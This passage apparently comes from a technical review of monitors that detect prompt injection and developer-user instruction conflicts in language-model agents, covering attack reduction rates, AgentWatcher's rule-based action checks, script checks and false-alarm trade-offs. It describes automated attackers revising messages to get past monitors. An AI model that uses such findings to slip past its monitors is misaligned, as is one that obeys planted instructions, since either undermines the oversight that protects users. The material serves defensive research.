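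A false alarm does less damage here than in a system that blocks replies, because the user still gets an answer. On compatible prompts, Gemma's success rate was 98.40% without a monitor, 97.89% with the input monitor and 98.26% with the output monitor. The main drawback is slower responses. Gemma's median response time was 46.8 seconds without a monitor, 54.8 with the input monitor (17% longer) and 69.4 with the output monitor (48% longer). These times come from prompts without a conflict, so they exclude restarts and rewrites.

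The monitors did less well against an automated attacker that revised its message up to eight times. The input monitor reduced successful attacks by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3, and the output monitor reduced them by 49% and 30%. The reductions were smaller on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The input monitor had raised an alarm in almost all the attacks that still succeeded, but the warning had not changed the reply. Withholding the reply after an alarm would have stopped most of these attacks, but it would also have blocked a reply after every false alarm.

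No published study appears to compare these monitors with entropy, refusal-token mass or an activation probe on the same developer-user conflicts. The monitors do have practical advantages, since they need no training data and work on closed models.

### Written rules and scripts

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules to check an agent's proposed action before the agent takes it. The system uses a language model's attention weights to find which parts of the outside text most influenced the action, and keeps three short stretches of that text, about 630 tokens in total. A second model then receives these stretches, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules about what counts as a planted instruction. It gives a short explanation and a verdict.

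On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher lowered the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while task success without attacks fell from 73% to 71%. Giving the second model all of the outside text worked almost as well, with 70% task success, so most of the protection on this benchmark came from the rule-based check. Selecting only part of the text helped more on some tasks with long documents.

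Each check took an average of 8.2 seconds on one GPU, so checking 10,000 actions would take almost 23 hours. Wang and colleagues recommend checking only risky actions, such as running shell commands or using passwords. If those were 5% of actions, the time would fall to just over an hour.

AgentWatcher would need different rules to detect conflicts between developer and user instructions. It treats the user's request as the legitimate task and looks for commands in outside text, so its rules give no grounds to flag a customer who asks for prose. It also flags planted instructions whether or not the agent obeys them. In one of the paper's examples, it raises an alarm over a request to transfer money even though the agent had only looked up a date. Operators could rewrite the rules to require that replies follow the developer's format whatever the user asks, but Wang and colleagues don't test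 this.

For a format rule, a script is even simpler, though some of its alarms will come from ordinary mistakes rather than conflicts. On compatible prompts with formatting and wording rules, Gemma-4-31B-IT failed the script's check 3.9% of the time without a monitor. At that rate, 9,900 conversations without conflicts would produce about 384 alarms, but most of the flagged replies would still be faulty.

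Scripts can also be wrong. Kariyappa and Suh had to exclude failures where the script enforced something the visible instruction didn't clearly require. A company that writes both the rule and the script can avoid most such mismatches.

### Blocking, reviewing and comparing versions

Whether to block replies live depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With ELCD's 2.67% false-alarm rate, the operator would block 264 compliant replies to stop 95 violations, which is worthwhile only if a violation does at least 2.8 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked reply. At a 16.59% rate, it would have to do 17 times as much. Helping with a weapon easily does that much harm, but giving a refund policy in the wrong format usually doesn't. For format rules, blocking or regenerating a reply is defensible when a script finds the error. For rules that need judgement, asking a model to check and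 rewrite the reply is the better-supported option, provided the developer has measured how often it raises false alarms. The evidence for entropy, refusal-token mass, length and hesitation wording isn't good enough to justify blocking replies based on these signals alone.

False alarms matter less when a detector is used to choose conversations for human review. Suppose staff can read 200 of the 10,000 conversations. A random sample would contain about 2 violations. A sample of the conversations ELCD flags would contain about 53 at the lower false-alarm rate and 11 at the higher one, so even when about 19 in 20 alarms are false, staff would find over five times as many violations as they would by reading at random. Staff would also need to read some unflagged conversations to learn what the detector misses. This is slow when the detector misses few violations. At the lower false-alarm rate,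 5 violations would remain among 9,641 unflagged conversations, so staff would have to read about 1,900 of them to find one.

Alarm counts are a poor way to compare two versions of a model. If violations doubled from 100 to 200, the detector with the 2.67% false-alarm rate would raise about 452 alarms instead of 359. If violations stayed at 100 but the new version's activations pushed the false-alarm rate up to 3.6%, it would raise about 451. To tell these cases apart, the developer would have to recalibrate the detector for each version using replies labelled by a script or a person, and could compare the versions from those labels alone. Speed matters little in offline tests, so the developer can run each prompt several times and check every reply. The developer should use these checks to judge which version is better, though entropy and probes may help explain why one version breaks the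 rules more often.
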